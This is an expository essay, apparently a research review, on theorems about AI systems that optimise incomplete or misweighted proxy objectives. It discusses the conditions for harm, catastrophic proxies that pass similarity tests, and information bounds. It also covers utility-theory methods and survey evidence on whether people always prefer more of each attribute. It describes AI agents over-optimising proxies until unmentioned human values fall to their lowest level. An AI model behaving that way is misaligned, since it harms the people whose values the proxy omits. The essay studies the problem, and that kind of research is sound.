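Neither condition is true by definition, and Neth's two reasons for expecting them to hold are informal. The first is an analogy with bargaining. If each attribute were a party negotiating over fixed resources, a fair settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. But attributes, unlike negotiating parties, cannot refuse a deal that gives them nothing, so the analogy only suggests that balance is common. The second is that the world is usually the way it is for some reason, and anyone who cannot measure everything that matters should hesitate to change it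 radically. This argument is weaker where the present state is bad, so Actual Balance needs checking case by case.

### Checking Actual Balance

The check needs two numbers for each unmentioned attribute k that is currently above its lower bound. One is true utility now, U(s⁰). The other is the best utility attainable with k at its lower bound bₖ:

mₖ = max { U(s) : s is feasible and sₖ = bₖ }.

Actual Balance holds if U(s⁰) > mₖ for at least one such k. In the two-attribute world with y's lower bound at 0, mₖ is the utility of the corner (4.25, 0).

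| Start | True utility | Utility now | Best utility with y = 0 | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | x + y | 6 | 4.25 | Holds |
| (2, 2) | x + y | 4 | 4.25 | Fails |
| (3, 3) | 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) | 0.998 | 0.986 | Holds |
| (3, 3) | x − (y − 2)² | 2 | 0.25 | Holds |

If the world starts at (2, 2), it is poor enough that the human gains even from a robot that ignores beauty. The best feasible state still has y = 3.32, so Minimal Balance holds.

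The bounded utility function in the third row violates Compactness but still passes, because it orders the states the same way as x + y. The gap has shrunk from 1.75 to about 0.012, but its size depends on the scale, and only its sign matters for Actual Balance.

In the last row, true utility is not strictly increasing, so the assumption that the NeurIPS reviewers questioned is false. Utility has an ideal point at y = 2, so at (3, 3) there is already too much beauty. As the robot lowers y and raises x, utility climbs from 2 to about 4, then falls to 0.25 as y drops from near its ideal point to 0. The proxy still does harm in the end, because utility finishes below where it started.

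Actual Balance is stricter than necessary when there are several unmentioned attributes. Suppose again that the four attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's ranking example start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total utility of 16, and that the sum of their squares is capped at 100. The proxy omits content diversity and community well-being. If only well-being were at zero, the other three attributes could total about 17.3, more than the initial 16. The same is true of diversity, so Actual Balance fails. The human still loses, because the robot drives both attributes to zero and the best possible total is then about 14.1. It is better to compare the initial utility with the best total possible when all the unmentioned attributes are at their lower bounds at once, as Theorem 1 permits.

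A designer who has already chosen the proxy can go further and compare the present state only with the states that maximise the proxy. Finding those states requires the proxy and the constraint function but no knowledge of human values. The designer then only needs to establish whether people would prefer the present state to those states. Actual Balance still has an advantage if the proxy is not yet fixed, because it applies to every proxy that leaves out k.

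Neth measures the size of the loss in two ways. Actual proxy loss is U(s⁰) − U(s*), which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible utility minus U(s*), about 2.4 from either start. Discovering and maximising true utility would therefore be worthwhile even if the process reduced utility by up to 2.4 units. Unlike the yes-or-no check, these figures require a scale on which differences in utility are meaningful.

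The check covers only where the robot ends up, not how fast it gets there. From (3, 3), a robot that wastes nothing first uses the spare budget to raise x, which takes true utility to about 6.58. True utility then stays above its starting value of 6 until y has fallen to 2, so a designer who stopped the robot before that point would have gained from a proxy that fails in the long run. Neth suggests stopping as soon as things get worse, which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but concedes that the damage may be delayed or have some other cause.

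The check also requires some knowledge of true utility at the lower bound, where that knowledge matters most and is hardest to get. People have experienced the present state, but usually not a world without beauty or without significant research. A utility function estimated from choices can supply the missing value only if it remains reliable at the lower bound.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

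An AI system whose goal includes everything people care about may still weigh those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues model researchers who train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to human values, and then deploy it. As the agent's optimising power grows, it shifts probability towards states it values more, until almost all the probability lies on states it values at close to the maximum. Its value function is catastrophic if this takes expected human value to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimisation method. It is η-catastrophic if expected human value always ends at η or below.

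They apply this to a finite world, a continuous world and a world described by attributes. In the finite world, human values range from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best. The agent passes the test if its values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. The states do not have to consist of attributes, so this case uses neither continuity nor monotonicity.

In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with a train approaching each. Both trains should go straight. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash.

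| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4. One way to optimise is to multiply the starting probability of each state by eᵏᵍ, where g is the agent's value for the state and k is its optimising power, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, expected human value falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to about 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50.

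Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, some catastrophic proxy passes the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. An error about one state is enough, because the agent can give the worst state a value of 1. Twenty on-off switches have over a million possible states, so a safe test would have to reject a proxy that is wrong about even one of them.

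The result depends on humans valuing no state at 1, the top of the scale. If they valued two straight trains at 1, the agent would have to undervalue that state as well as overvalue the crash, which takes two errors. In general, if human values take at least three levels, the number of errors required is one more than the number of perfect states (those valued at 1).

In the continuous world, a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions. The human's and the agent's value functions are both continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers sample states at random, and the agent passes if the probability that its value differs from the human's by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic value function passes however small α and β are.

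The harmful proxy is a copy of the human values with a thin spike added that rises to 1 at the state humans like least. A second spike, falling to 0 somewhere else, keeps the agent's values on the same scale. If the world is a line of length 1, researchers sample it evenly and β is 1%, two spikes each narrower than 0.005 are enough. The proof does not assume that more of anything is better, but it requires human values to be continuous. Continuity ensures that human value is also low close to the tip of the first spike, where the agent concentrates.

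An alignment test would be sound if it showed that the agent's values are within ε of human values in every state, because the agent's most preferred state would then be at most 2ε worse for humans than their own best state. Testing a finite sample of states cannot show this if we assume only continuity, since a continuous function can rise arbitrarily steeply between two sampled states. The test needs a stronger assumption, such as a known maximum slope.

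### Proxies that misweigh attributes

In the attribute world, human utility and the proxy both satisfy the disputed assumptions of continuity and strict monotonicity, and they differ only in how they trade one attribute against another. When the feasible set is bounded, the theorem mentioned earlier implies that the lowest-valued state on the Pareto frontier determines how much harm such a proxy can do.

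Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. The agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and can measure both accurately. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. A proxy can strictly increase in both attributes and still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum, so including satisfaction in the goal does not guarantee a compromise.

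The shape of the feasible set determines how far the proxy's weights must be from the true weights to cause harm. In the two-attribute world, let x be meals and y be satisfaction. True utility is x + y, and the proxy gives y a smaller weight.

| Weight of y in the proxy | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 1/4 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 1/9 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
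| 1/19 or less | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

If the proxy undervalues satisfaction by half, the human loses less than 3% of the highest feasible utility. Starting from (3, 3), the human ends up worse off than at the start only if the proxy undervalues satisfaction by more than a factor of four.

A proxy with the wrong weights does more harm when the frontier is straight than when it is curved. Cross and colleagues mention a human who values 2a + b and an agent that values a + 2b. Under the curved constraint 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20, the human gets about 9.2 out of a possible 10.2. If the constraint is a + b ≤ 5 and neither attribute can be negative, the agent puts everything into b, and the human gets 5 out of a possible 10.

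The theorem assumes that true utility is monotonic, but the proof in the appendix does not use this assumption. In one direction, the proxy is strictly increasing, so its maximum lies on the frontier. Because true utility is continuous, it converges to its value at that point as the agent approaches the point. In the other direction, the proof takes a bad point on the frontier and builds a continuous, strictly increasing proxy whose only maximum is at that point. Because true utility is continuous, nearby states are almost as bad.

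The theorem therefore also covers people who can have too much of something, and their position may be worse. Suppose true utility in the two-attribute world is −(x − 2)² − (y − 2)², so that (2, 2) is ideal and worth 0. This ideal uses only 8 of the 20 units, but maximizing any strictly increasing proxy uses all 20 and leads to the frontier, where utility is about −3.5 at best and −9.05 at worst. Harm is certain in this example, rather than merely possible, because the proxy is built on the false assumption that more is always better.

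### Existence and likelihood

A catastrophic proxy can exist without being likely. The spike in the continuous world is an unnatural function, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the probability of a bad proxy would require a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. This distribution could favour simple functions, but Cross and colleagues note that the choice of universal Turing machine, the abstract computer used to define simplicity, can make the probability of any given function as large or small as one likes.

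*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the effect of optimising a proxy depends on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the goal, a very high proxy score usually reflects real value, and selecting harder for the proxy continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. A rare error can therefore matter more than many moderate ones if it is large enough to determine which state scores highest, even though it barely changes the average agreement between the proxy and the goal.

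Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond existence by calculating how much information about human preferences a safe proxy must contain. Their world has a countable set of outcomes, and the proof requires neither continuity nor monotonicity. The number of bits must be at least

(1/p) × D,

where p is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about that particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the required level of safety exceeds what an agent would achieve by maximising a goal unrelated to human preferences. A proxy with less information than this performs below the safety threshold on average, when a sufficiently capable agent maximises it.

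The bound depends heavily on its inputs. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding level for an unrelated goal is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy would need millions or billions of them, since most would turn out to be unattainable.

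The main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of a nearly identical one. This is nearly the opposite of what people usually mean when they assume continuity. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that each have a single value, but the clusters are still independent of one another. The bound can then be much smaller if a capable agent can reliably reach some outcome in a cluster, though they argue that this is unlikely.

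They also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can benefit from a proxy that contains very little information. If the best policies chosen without any information sometimes differ in quality, then some proxy, optimised weakly enough, will do better on average than any of those policies.

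## Defining attributes so that more is better

Whether utility increases in every attribute depends partly on what people want and partly on how we describe the world. Suppose a person likes a room best at 21 degrees. Their utility is not monotonic in temperature, but it is monotonic in closeness to 21 degrees. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, so nobody can test monotonicity before choosing the attributes.

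### Choosing the attributes

Multi-attribute utility theory, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered to summarise in their reply to the reviewers, includes a procedure for drawing up that list. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in a 1976 textbook. Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) defined an attribute as a scale that measures how far a person has achieved an objective. The analyst therefore lists the objectives first, then picks a scale for each, asks whether the person always prefers more on that scale, and checks that the answer stays the same whatever the levels of the other attributes.

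One of Keeney's early subjects was the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The size of the stock would have been a poor attribute, because a large stock prevents shortages but leaves more blood to expire. Keeney instead used the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have and the percentage of blood that expired before use. Less of either is better, whatever the level of the other.

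The list of attributes should contain ends, not means. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the British civil service's Government Analysis Function suggests finding the ends by asking a series of "how" and "why" questions. In its example of a training centre, the list includes capacity but not the number of trainers, because hiring trainers is only one way to raise capacity. This matters for monotonicity because a means can stop helping, as when every classroom is in use and another trainer may add nothing.

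Each objective then needs a scale. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* says a good scale should have five properties. It should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Monotonicity is not among them, so the analyst has to check it separately by asking how much the person values different levels. The Government Analysis Function recommends giving the worst level a value of 0 and the best a value of 100, then asking which level lies halfway between them in value. For a call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour might add 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 only about 10. In rare cases the value curve peaks partway along the scale. The academic definition of a value function excludes such curves, but many practitioners use them anyway.

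These checks cover only the range of levels the analyst asks about. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem modelled how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings. Fuel left at touchdown ranged from 15 to 250 gallons, so the study did not cover an empty tank. The theorems about AI systems, however, concern attributes at their lower bounds.

### Preferential independence

Whether more of an attribute is better can depend on another attribute. For a farmer, more rain is good when the soil is dry and bad when it is waterlogged, so utility is not increasing in rainfall, even if more rain would be welcome today. The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore a person who refuses to state a preference because "it depends", and advises them to revise the list of objectives. Here the analyst could replace rainfall with what the farmer wants it for, such as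 a good harvest.

Decision analysts also check whether trade-offs between attributes depend on the levels of other attributes. Keeney calls two attributes preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between combinations of the two do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. The teaching notes *Decision analysis* describe a test for three attributes, in which a gain in one that exactly makes up for a loss in another must still do so when the third changes. In one study in Keeney's survey, nine school officials and committee members answered questions about budgets for four subjects. The attributes were the percentages of pupils who reached the expected standard in each subject, and every pair passed the test.

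Neither preferential independence nor monotonicity implies the other. Someone may always want more money, more free time and better health, but pay more for an hour of free time when healthy enough to enjoy it. Their utility is strictly increasing in all three attributes, but the trade-off between money and free time depends on health. Conversely, suppose utility is money plus quiet minus (T − 21)², where T is the temperature. No trade-off between two of these attributes depends on the third, yet utility peaks at 21 degrees. An analyst who has verified preferential independence must still check whether utility rises with each attribute.

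Preferential independence does help with another assumption, additive separability, which Proposition 1, the test for Compactness, requires. Listening for "it depends" is a practical way to check it. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) confirms that if there are at least three attributes and every pair is independent of the rest, an additive value function, with one term for each attribute, can represent the person's ranking. But this result concerns only the ranking of states, so it supports only the weaker form of Compactness, which uses just that ranking.

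Choices between gambles require a further condition, which Keeney calls utility independence: preferences between gambles on one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. If one attribute meets this condition, and each pair that contains it is preferentially independent of the rest, then utility has one of two forms:

u = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ), or

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ(xₙ)).

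Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the person's utility for attribute i alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each constant kᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and k is greater than −1 and not zero. In both forms, u rises whenever any uᵢ rises, because every factor that multiplies uᵢ is positive. But uᵢ may rise and then fall as xᵢ increases. In the theory, utility therefore strictly increases with how much a person values the temperature, but it need not increase with the temperature itself.

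### Three repairs

If people want less of something, the analyst can reverse its sign, so that pollution becomes clean air and distance from a main road becomes closeness to it. If a proxy leaves out clean air, Theorem 1 implies that pollution rises to its highest possible level, so the analyst needs to estimate that level instead of using zero as the bound.

If people want a particular level of an attribute, the analyst can replace the attribute with closeness to that level, such as −|T − 21| for room temperature. This works only if the target is fixed. Someone in a thick jumper may prefer 18 degrees, and then closeness to 21 fails the "it depends" test. Closeness to the ideal temperature for the clothes a person is wearing would pass, but the analyst cannot measure it with a thermometer alone.

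An analyst can split an attribute that is good for one reason and bad for another. For example, time on a website is good when users find something worthwhile there and bad when it keeps them from sleep. The analyst can replace it with two attributes, hours users are later glad to have spent and freedom from hours they regret. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a similar separation in their ranking example, where watch-time measures advertising revenue and the quality of engagement is a separate attribute.

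### Attributes that are good by definition

Such repairs suggest an easy defence of strict monotonicity, which is to define attributes as things people want more of and to repair anything else before listing it. Neth hints at this defence in remarking that strict increase captures the idea that attributes are good. The defence makes the assumption true, but it would do so for any preferences that a utility function can represent. In the extreme case, the analyst could use utility itself as the only attribute. Utility is strictly increasing in itself, but a proxy then has no second attribute to leave out, so the theorems don't apply.

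Even with a more useful list, designers often cannot measure the new attributes, which is why they use proxies. In Neth's examples, people care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but count steps. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* considers people who receive a ready-made list of attributes with no chance to think about their objectives. In its method, the person names the objectives, models how the listed attributes affect each one, and states preferences over the objectives. This separates the raw quantities from what people want and makes the link between them testable.

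The theorems also assume that the proxy is increasing, and changing the attributes to suit the human can break that assumption.

Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, each degree of heating costs one pound, and a person has 20 pounds to spend on heating and other comforts. If T is the room temperature and m is spending on other comforts, the constraint is (T − 5) + m ≤ 20. The person's true utility is m − 2|T − 21|, and the designer gives the robot T as the proxy.

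| Temperature (the proxy) | Spending on other comforts | Closeness to 21 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| 21 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 23 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 25 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

True utility is strictly increasing in closeness and in m, but the proxy is not increasing in closeness, or even a function of closeness and m. Rooms at 19 and 23 degrees are equally close to 21, yet the proxy is higher at 23 for any fixed m. Splitting temperature into "warm enough" and "cool enough" does not help, because the proxy then rises with the first attribute and falls with the second. A proxy that counts all hours spent on a website has the same problem, since it increases when users spend more time that they later regret.

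Keeping degrees as the attribute is simpler. The proxy and the constraint function are both strictly increasing in T, and the constraint function is also strictly increasing in m. Theorem 1 assumes nothing about true utility, so it applies, and the robot drives m to zero. Whether this is harmful then depends on Actual Balance. If the room starts at 19 degrees, utility starts at 2 but can be at most 0 when m is zero, so the person must end up worse off. For results about harm, it is usually better to choose attributes that make the proxy and the constraint function increasing, and to allow true utility any shape.

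Even if the designer manages to use closeness as the proxy, no continuous, strictly increasing constraint function can describe the room, because closeness cannot rise above zero. A room at exactly 21 degrees is feasible both with four pounds of other comforts and with none. A strictly increasing constraint function would therefore be below zero when there are none. If the function were also continuous, a slightly higher closeness would then be feasible, but closeness is already at its maximum.

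This failure is good for the person because Theorem 1 no longer guarantees the loss. A robot that maximises closeness can stop at 21 degrees and leave the other four pounds unused, as an ordinary thermostat would. It might still waste them, since the proxy gives it no reason not to. Clean air has a similar ceiling if pollution can reach zero.

### Gains that cost nothing

Readers of the 2020 paper have argued online about another consequence of a strictly increasing constraint function. One commenter took it to mean that nobody can gain anything without giving something up. In the commenter's example, a person who is miserable from sleeping on the floor for no reason decides to sleep in bed instead. The second state is better in every way, and the commenter thought the model excluded it, along with more efficient designs and deals that prevent a war. Another commenter replied that every improvement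 does use something up, if only computation, and that strictly increasing utility was the weaker assumption. The second commenter later recognised that they had been discussing different assumptions. An improvement can use up a little of something and still leave everyone much better off, whereas the first commenter had objected that the model made such gains impossible.

The model allows some attributes to rise without others falling, because the world need not start at the limit of the constraint. When C(s) is below zero, continuity means that every attribute can rise a little at once. This uses up some of the room under the constraint, but the human loses nothing because that room is not an attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write only that raising some attributes without lowering others "eventually hits the feasibility constraint".

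The ranking example starts in such a state, with a fifth of the cap unused. All four attributes can rise by about 0.58 before reaching the cap. Alternatively, the robot can raise revenue and engagement quality to about 3.74 each while leaving diversity and well-being at 6, which takes true utility from 16 to about 19.5. The person sleeping on the floor starts in a similar state and can move to the bed without leaving the feasible set.

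The commenter is right about states where C(s) = 0 and no room is left. But the constraint represents physical limits, and it seems unlikely that people have already used every efficient design and made every mutually beneficial deal.

How the robot uses the spare room depends on our other assumptions about it. An efficient robot, in the sense of Theorem 3, does not lower any unmentioned attribute below its starting level while room remains. Without that assumption, the model allows the robot to gain a tiny amount of revenue while destroying an enormous amount of diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only way to guarantee that such a robot causes no loss is to switch it off immediately.

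A strictly increasing constraint function excludes attributes that depend on one another, which are common in the real world, because it implies that the robot can lower any attribute without having to lower the others. Suppose a factory's output o can be at most 2h, where h is its workers' health, and both share a budget, o + h ≤ 12. A robot told to maximise output stops at an output of 8 and a health level of 4. It does not let health fall to zero, because workers with zero health can produce nothing.

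Theorem 1 does not apply to the factory, because below a health level of 4, better health makes more output possible instead of less. The workers may still be worse off than before, but the robot has a reason to protect the part of their health that output depends on. Anyone applying the theorem should therefore check whether lowering each unmentioned attribute, all the way to its lower bound, would free something the robot could use.

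## Testing whether people prefer more of each attribute

Once an analyst has chosen a list of attributes, people's choices can contradict the claim that more of each is better. The direct test is to offer people two options, one of which dominates the other, meaning it has at least as much of every attribute and more of at least one. If utility is strictly increasing, nobody should prefer the dominated option, so the analyst counts how often people pick it.

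Most of the evidence comes from discrete choice experiments in health. In these surveys, people choose repeatedly between options, such as treatments with different benefits, risks and prices. Researchers fit a discrete choice model to the answers, and many add a dominance test.

### What a dominated choice can mean

Suppose two options differ in only one attribute. If utility is only weakly increasing in that attribute, the option with less of it may be just as good, and people who see no difference will pick it about half the time. A rate near 50% is therefore a sign of indifference, while a rate well above 50% suggests that more of the attribute makes an option worse. Few tests let people answer "equally good", although this would directly distinguish weak from strict monotonicity.

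People also make slips. The logit model, the most common discrete choice model, allows for them by adding a random error to the utility of each option. If the better option has a utility advantage of d, the chance that someone picks the dominated one is

1 / (1 + eᵈ).

This is 50% when d is 0, 27% when d is 1 and 5% when d is 3. So strictly increasing utility with random error predicts some failures, and more of them when the two options are close.

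Asking each person two such questions helps to tell slips from preferences. If 4% of people fail each question because of independent slips, only about one person in 600 will fail both. If 4% prefer less of the attribute, they will fail both. Someone who answers at random will fail both a quarter of the time.

### How often people fail

*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 health choice experiments from 2015 and found dominance tests in 28 of them. Across the 24 samples with a known failure rate, the rate ranged from 0% to 21%, with a median of about 4%, and only one sample exceeded 10%. That sample came from a survey about nurses who prescribe medicines. Neither option in its test dominated the other, so the 21% failure rate is not evidence against monotonicity.

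Failure rates in other surveys are similar or somewhat higher. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, the share of students who chose a dominated job ranged from 3% in pharmacy to 8% in nursing. In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, fewer than 22% of participants failed the tests in two practice questions.

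Tervonen and colleagues also asked whether the failures were more common than random error would predict. They put each study's estimated utilities into the logit formula and compared the predicted failure rate with the observed rate. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Subject of the survey | People | Chose the dominated option | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 683 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
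| Priorities in genetic testing | 608 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Breast cancer treatments | 155 | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Diabetes drugs | 245 | 4.3% | 25.8% |
| Fair allocation of health care | 656 | 5.0% | 36.6% |
| Genetic test before epilepsy treatment | 82 | 6.1% | 49.4% |

Of the 14 tests compared, seven had significantly fewer failures than predicted, five had about as many, and two had more. The two excesses were only a few failures each. The breast cancer survey had nine failures where the model predicts about five, and a vaccine survey of 449 people had three where the model predicts fewer than one.

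Random error is therefore enough to explain nearly all of these failures. In half the tests the logit model predicts too many failures, probably because it assumes as much random error in an obvious choice as in a difficult trade-off. Some of the high predictions also come from poor estimates. In the epilepsy survey, the fitted utilities were so imprecise that the model could hardly distinguish any two options.

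Low failure rates support strict increase less than they appear to. Researchers usually run the test on attributes whose direction seems obvious, such as the risk of death. Of the studies in the review, eight included the test to check understanding, four to check attention, and only three to test rationality. The typical test also covers a single pair of options, often far apart, whereas strict increase has to hold at every level. A 4% failure rate on one pair makes it likely that most people prefer the better end of the scale to the worse end, but their utility could still be flat or peak somewhere in between.

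### Deleting the people who fail

In 46% of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed, researchers excluded participants who failed a dominance test. This weakens the fitted utilities as evidence of monotonicity, because some of the people who appeared to violate it are no longer in the data. In ten studies, researchers checked whether the exclusions changed the fitted model and found that they did not. That is reassuring, although excluding a few people would hardly change an average anyway.

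Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argued against the practice because some answers that researchers call irrational may express valid preferences. Deleting them can bias the sample and weaken the statistical estimates, and random utility models may accommodate such answers without deleting them. Tervonen and colleagues add that the excluded people may have more trouble than others with numbers or medical language.

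A dominated choice can also be sensible if people infer something that the survey left out. Tervonen and colleagues give the example of cost, since some people may take a higher cost as a sign of better care. Someone who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical clinics for this reason appears to violate monotonicity in price, but is choosing the clinic they expect to be better. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, looked for such reasoning by having people think aloud as they answered questions testing monotonicity and other axioms.

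The tests are not good at identifying careless respondents either. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) compared dominance tests and repeated questions with a statistical check of how well a model fits each person's answers, and found that both did considerably worse than the check in all but one scenario. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a "failure" as an unexpected response and investigate it.

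Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, gave other researchers a program for checking their data and received results for 55 data sets. They found that published studies rarely report such checks, even though the program could run several of them on most data sets. The most common check was for attribute dominance, which looks for people who always choose the option that is best on one attribute. Despite its name, it is not a dominance test. The check with the most failures was stability, or whether people answer the same way when a question is repeated. If people often contradict their own earlier answers, some of their dominated choices must be mistakes too.

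### A dominated option that most people chose

The failure rate was far higher in a survey of heart failure patients. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, analysed the answers of 626 patients who chose between two implantable devices and no device. In a training question where both devices carried extra risks and offered no benefit, 54% of the patients still chose one of them.

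The researchers had randomly assigned half of these 340 patients to see a message saying that the device would not improve their daily activities but could kill them or cause complications. They could then answer again, and 71% still chose a device.

Simple random error cannot account for both figures. If the patients had seen no difference between the three options, two-thirds would have chosen a device by chance, so the 54% alone could reflect a preference for no device combined with a lot of error. But if every patient had the same preferences and each answer were an independent random draw, no more than 54% should have chosen a device the second time, and the message should have lowered that figure. Many of the 71% must have consistently leaned towards a device, or at least been reluctant to change their answer.

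The 340 patients who failed the test had accepted a risk for nothing in return, but their later choices suggest that they did not want more risk. Genie and colleagues fitted a model to those choices and found that utility fell as the risk of death within 30 days rose. Compared with no risk, utility was lower by 0.23 at a risk of 2%, 0.61 at 5%, 1.20 at 10% and 1.35 at 15%.

Patients seem to have valued the device itself. In the full sample, both devices had a positive utility that their listed attributes could not explain. Patients may have assumed that a doctor would not offer a useless device, or preferred doing something to doing nothing. In either case, the survey had left out an attribute that mattered to them. The dominance held only for the attributes the researchers listed, so the result does not refute the assumption that utility strictly increases with safety.

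The message raised the predicted chance of choosing no device in the later questions from about 10% to 18%, including in questions where the devices offered benefits. It also made choices about 25% less consistent, although the researchers had expected it to make them more consistent. Some patients may have taken it as a hint that they should refuse devices. Explaining a dominance test to see whether a violation persists may therefore change the preferences being studied.

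Genie and colleagues also sorted the 340 patients statistically into three groups and checked the order of the risk levels within each. The estimates for 2%, 5% and 10% risks of death were mostly in the expected order, but the study could not show in any group that patients considered 15% worse than 10%. In the two larger groups, 15% was estimated to be worse, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm it. In the smallest group, which disliked devices in general, 15% was estimated to be better, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The study therefore failed to confirm strict monotonicity at the top of the scale, which is much weaker than evidence of a reversal.

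One estimate looks like a reversal. A group of about a fifth of these patients appeared to prefer a 5% risk of complications to none, although 15% and 40% were worse than none. The formal tests of order started at 5%, so they did not cover the step from 0% to 5%. Zero risk was also the level used for the no-device option, so the estimate may again reflect how people felt about devices.

### More is worth less when seen alone

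In some experiments, people value the larger of two options less than the smaller one, but only when they see just one of the two. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked students how much they would pay for dinnerware sets in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces. Some students saw only one set, and others saw both.

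Two experiments with ice cream followed the same plan. In one, one vendor overfilled a five-ounce cup with seven ounces, and another put eight ounces in a ten-ounce cup. The other experiment used life-size drawings, without measurements, of an overfilled small cup and a larger cup filled to the brim.

| Experiment | Students | Smaller, seen alone | Larger, seen alone | Smaller, seen together | Larger, seen together |
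|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinnerware | 104 | $32.69 | $23.25 | $29.70 | $32.03 |
| Ice cream with measurements | 69 | $2.26 | $1.66 | $1.56 | $1.85 |
| Ice cream in drawings | 98 | $2.23 | $1.80 | $1.81 | $2.02 |

Students who saw only one dinnerware set offered about $9 less for the larger set than for the smaller one, while those who saw both offered about $2 more for it. Hsee argues that people find it hard to judge a quantity such as eight ounces of ice cream by itself, so they compare it with whatever is at hand, such as the size of the cup. An overflowing cup therefore looks more generous than a half-empty one. When people see both options, they compare them with each other, and the difference in quantity is obvious.

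List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, found that the pattern seen in students answering hypothetical questions also occurs in a real market, the trade in collectable sports cards. Some collectors saw only a set of ten valuable cards, and others saw only the same ten with three cheaper cards added. The second group valued its set less than the first group did. Collectors who compared both sets valued the larger one more.

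Hsee notes that, strictly speaking, the separate valuations do not violate dominance. No student who saw only one set knowingly preferred fewer plates. The reversal disappears when people can compare the sets, which suggests that it is an error of evaluation, and a modeller can reasonably treat it as one.

The experiments also change more than one attribute at a time, so they do not test strict increase directly. The eight-ounce serving came in a bigger cup, and the larger dinnerware set contained nine more broken pieces. If cup size counts as an attribute, the ice cream results fit a utility function that rises with the amount of ice cream and falls with cup size. They contradict strict and weak increase only if ounces are the sole attribute and the separate prices measure utility.

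Hsee gives a reason not to dismiss the separate prices altogether. People usually eat one ice cream without thinking about another, so a separate valuation may predict their enjoyment better than a comparison does. Which to use depends on what true utility is meant to represent. Side-by-side valuations are better evidence of what someone would judge knowing all the options, but cup size may belong in the utility function if true utility means how people feel as they live with the result.

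### Lotteries valued below their worst prize

Uncertainty can produce a similar effect. Hsee cites an experiment in which Birnbaum and colleagues (1992) found that people could place a higher value on a gamble between $96 and $0 than on one between $96 and $24 at the same odds.

Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), in *The Uncertainty Effect*, asked one group how much they would pay for a $50 gift certificate for a bookshop and another how much they would pay for a lottery ticket that would win either a $50 or a $100 certificate, with equal chances. On average, people offered about $26 for the certificate and $16 for the lottery, even though the lottery's worst prize was the same $50 certificate. Almost every theory of choice under risk implies that a lottery is worth at least as much as its worst prize.

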